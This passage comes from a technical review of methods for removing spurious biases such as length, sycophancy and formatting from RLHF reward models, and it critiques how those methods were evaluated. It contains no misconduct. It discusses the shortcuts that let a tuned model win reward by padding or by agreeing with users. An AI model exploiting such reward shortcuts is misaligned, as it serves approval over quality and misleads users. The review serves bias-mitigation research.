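A second version of the method partly addresses this by comparing winning answers only with other winning answers, and losing answers only with other losing ones. In our example, once we know the verdict, correctness gives 0.178 bits of information about length, down from 0.456 without the verdict. The penalty would therefore conflict less with correctness, and wouldn't conflict at all if raters never made mistakes.

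Wang and colleagues ran one test with prompts in which the user suggested the correct answer but expressed doubt. They added a sycophantic phrase, "Yes, you are right.", to the winning answer in 80% of pairs and to the losing answer in the other 20%. They report that their method reduced the resulting bias, as well as biases involving length, irrelevant concepts and demographic groups. Because the user's suggestion was always correct, the test measures reliance on a stock phrase, not whether the reward model would reject an answer that agrees with a user's mistake.

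*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) extends this approach to several listed shortcuts at once. Its method, PRISM, penalises correlations between the score and each shortcut, which can again penalise a reward model for recognising correctness. PRISM also requires a larger score gap when two answers have similar length, tone and other listed features. This requirement is safer because the shortcuts cannot explain the verdict when both answers match on them.

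All three methods require developers to decide in advance which features should not matter and to measure those features in every answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the "true" causal relationships in their framework are those the user believes to be true. If raters really prefer longer answers, developers who use these penalties are deliberately making the reward model predict approval less accurately, in the hope that it will measure quality more accurately.

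### Adding counterfactual answers

Another option is to create comparisons that the original data lack. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, rewrite answers to change their length but not their content, or their content but not their length. If a reward model often reverses its preference between two answers when only the length changes, they treat the original preference as biased. They then shorten the longer, preferred answer to match the length of the other, and add this pair to the data with the other answer labeled as better.

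This assumes that the original preference was due to length alone. If shortening an answer removes a useful explanation, the new label may be wrong. Kim and colleagues use a classifier to check that the rewritten answers keep their meaning, so the method depends on how well the classifier detects lost details.

Crome, a method by Srivastava and colleagues, requires naming the causal features but not the spurious ones. A language model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse. The method trains the reward model to score the better version higher.

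Rewriting can also change other features. For example, a clearer answer may also be longer, so the reward model could learn from these pairs to reward length. Crome therefore attaches the same two answers to an unrelated question and labels them as a tie, because neither is relevant to the new question even though one is still longer.

Suppose a reward model gives *a* points for clearly answering the question and *b* points for every hundred words. If the clearer answer is a hundred words longer, it scores *a* + *b* points higher on the original question. When both answers are paired with an unrelated question, it scores only *b* points higher, and training on the tie label pushes *b* towards zero. Like the tie training of Moya and colleagues, this can remove a spurious preference without anyone identifying it.

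But a neural network might learn to reward length only when an answer is relevant to the question. That rule would fit both kinds of pair and would still encourage padding in ordinary use. Ruling it out requires pairs of relevant answers that differ in length but that someone has judged equally good.

Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. Srivastava and colleagues also report that it did better on reWordBench, which tests whether reward models stay accurate when answers are rewritten without changing their meaning. Because Crome did not target a fixed list of spurious features, this is better evidence of general robustness than a test on one bias chosen in advance.

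The added pairs also transfer the language model's judgements of quality to the reward model. Some of the improvement may come from these judgements rather than from changing one attribute at a time. Any such improvement would have appeared even if the language model had only chosen between ordinary answers.

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the prompt as a source of causal information. Their method, CARP, trains a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from an answer. The decoder is trained on four answers to each prompt, so it should learn to rely on what they share and ignore differences in style. CARP then uses the reconstruction error during reward-model training to favour answers that fit the prompt.

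The decoder ranked an original answer above a stylistically altered version in 87.7% of cases, but was close to chance at telling winning answers from losing ones. It therefore measures relevance much better than quality. Even so, adding its signal raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83%. Lu and colleagues had to switch the signal off for some pairs, because a safe refusal can look less relevant than a harmful answer. The method also assumes that spurious features are unrelated to the prompt. This would be false in the earlier example of medical experts, because jargon in the answers would make specialised questions easier to reconstruct.

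### Separating compression from causal information

The RewardBench gains reported for InfoRM, CARP and Crome come from different language models, training data and baselines, so they do not show whether causal information is more effective than compression.

InfoRM is the clearest case of compression working without other help, because it trains only on the original votes. Its results show that a bottleneck can make reward models more accurate on unfamiliar data and make tuning more stable, but not that the bottleneck found causal features. InfoRM also adds random noise and a different scoring network, so part of the gain could come from these changes. Comparing it with a model of the same design with β set to zero would help measure how much the penalty contributes.

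The new comparisons probably account for much of the gain in Crome and in the method of Kim and colleagues, because they supply cases that are rare in ordinary preference data. ReCouPLe, the robotics method that used written reasons, gives cleaner evidence that the use of causal information matters, because a rival method given the same reasons performed barely better than one given none.

Several of the tests are easier to pass than they appear because they cover only the biases that the methods were designed to reduce. Li and colleagues tested DIR on length, sycophancy and formatting, the three biases they had trained it to remove. Kim and colleagues built and tested a method for length, and Wang and colleagues tested each penalty on the bias it targeted. Such tests can show that a method works as designed, but can miss the kind of bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues studied.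 The same caution applies to the corrections that Fein and colleagues made after training.

An experiment could separate the effects of a bottleneck and of counterfactual pairs by training four reward models, one with both, one with neither and two with only one of them. The researchers would add two spurious features to the training data, one that predicts votes only because it accompanies a causal feature and another that predicts them through a hidden common cause. They would then vary each feature alone and measure how the scores change. A bottleneck might remove the first feature without any counterfactual pairs. It should remove the second only if that feature improves the prediction too little to outweigh the penalty for encoding it, whereas well-made counterfactual pairs could remove it even if it predicts votes strongly.
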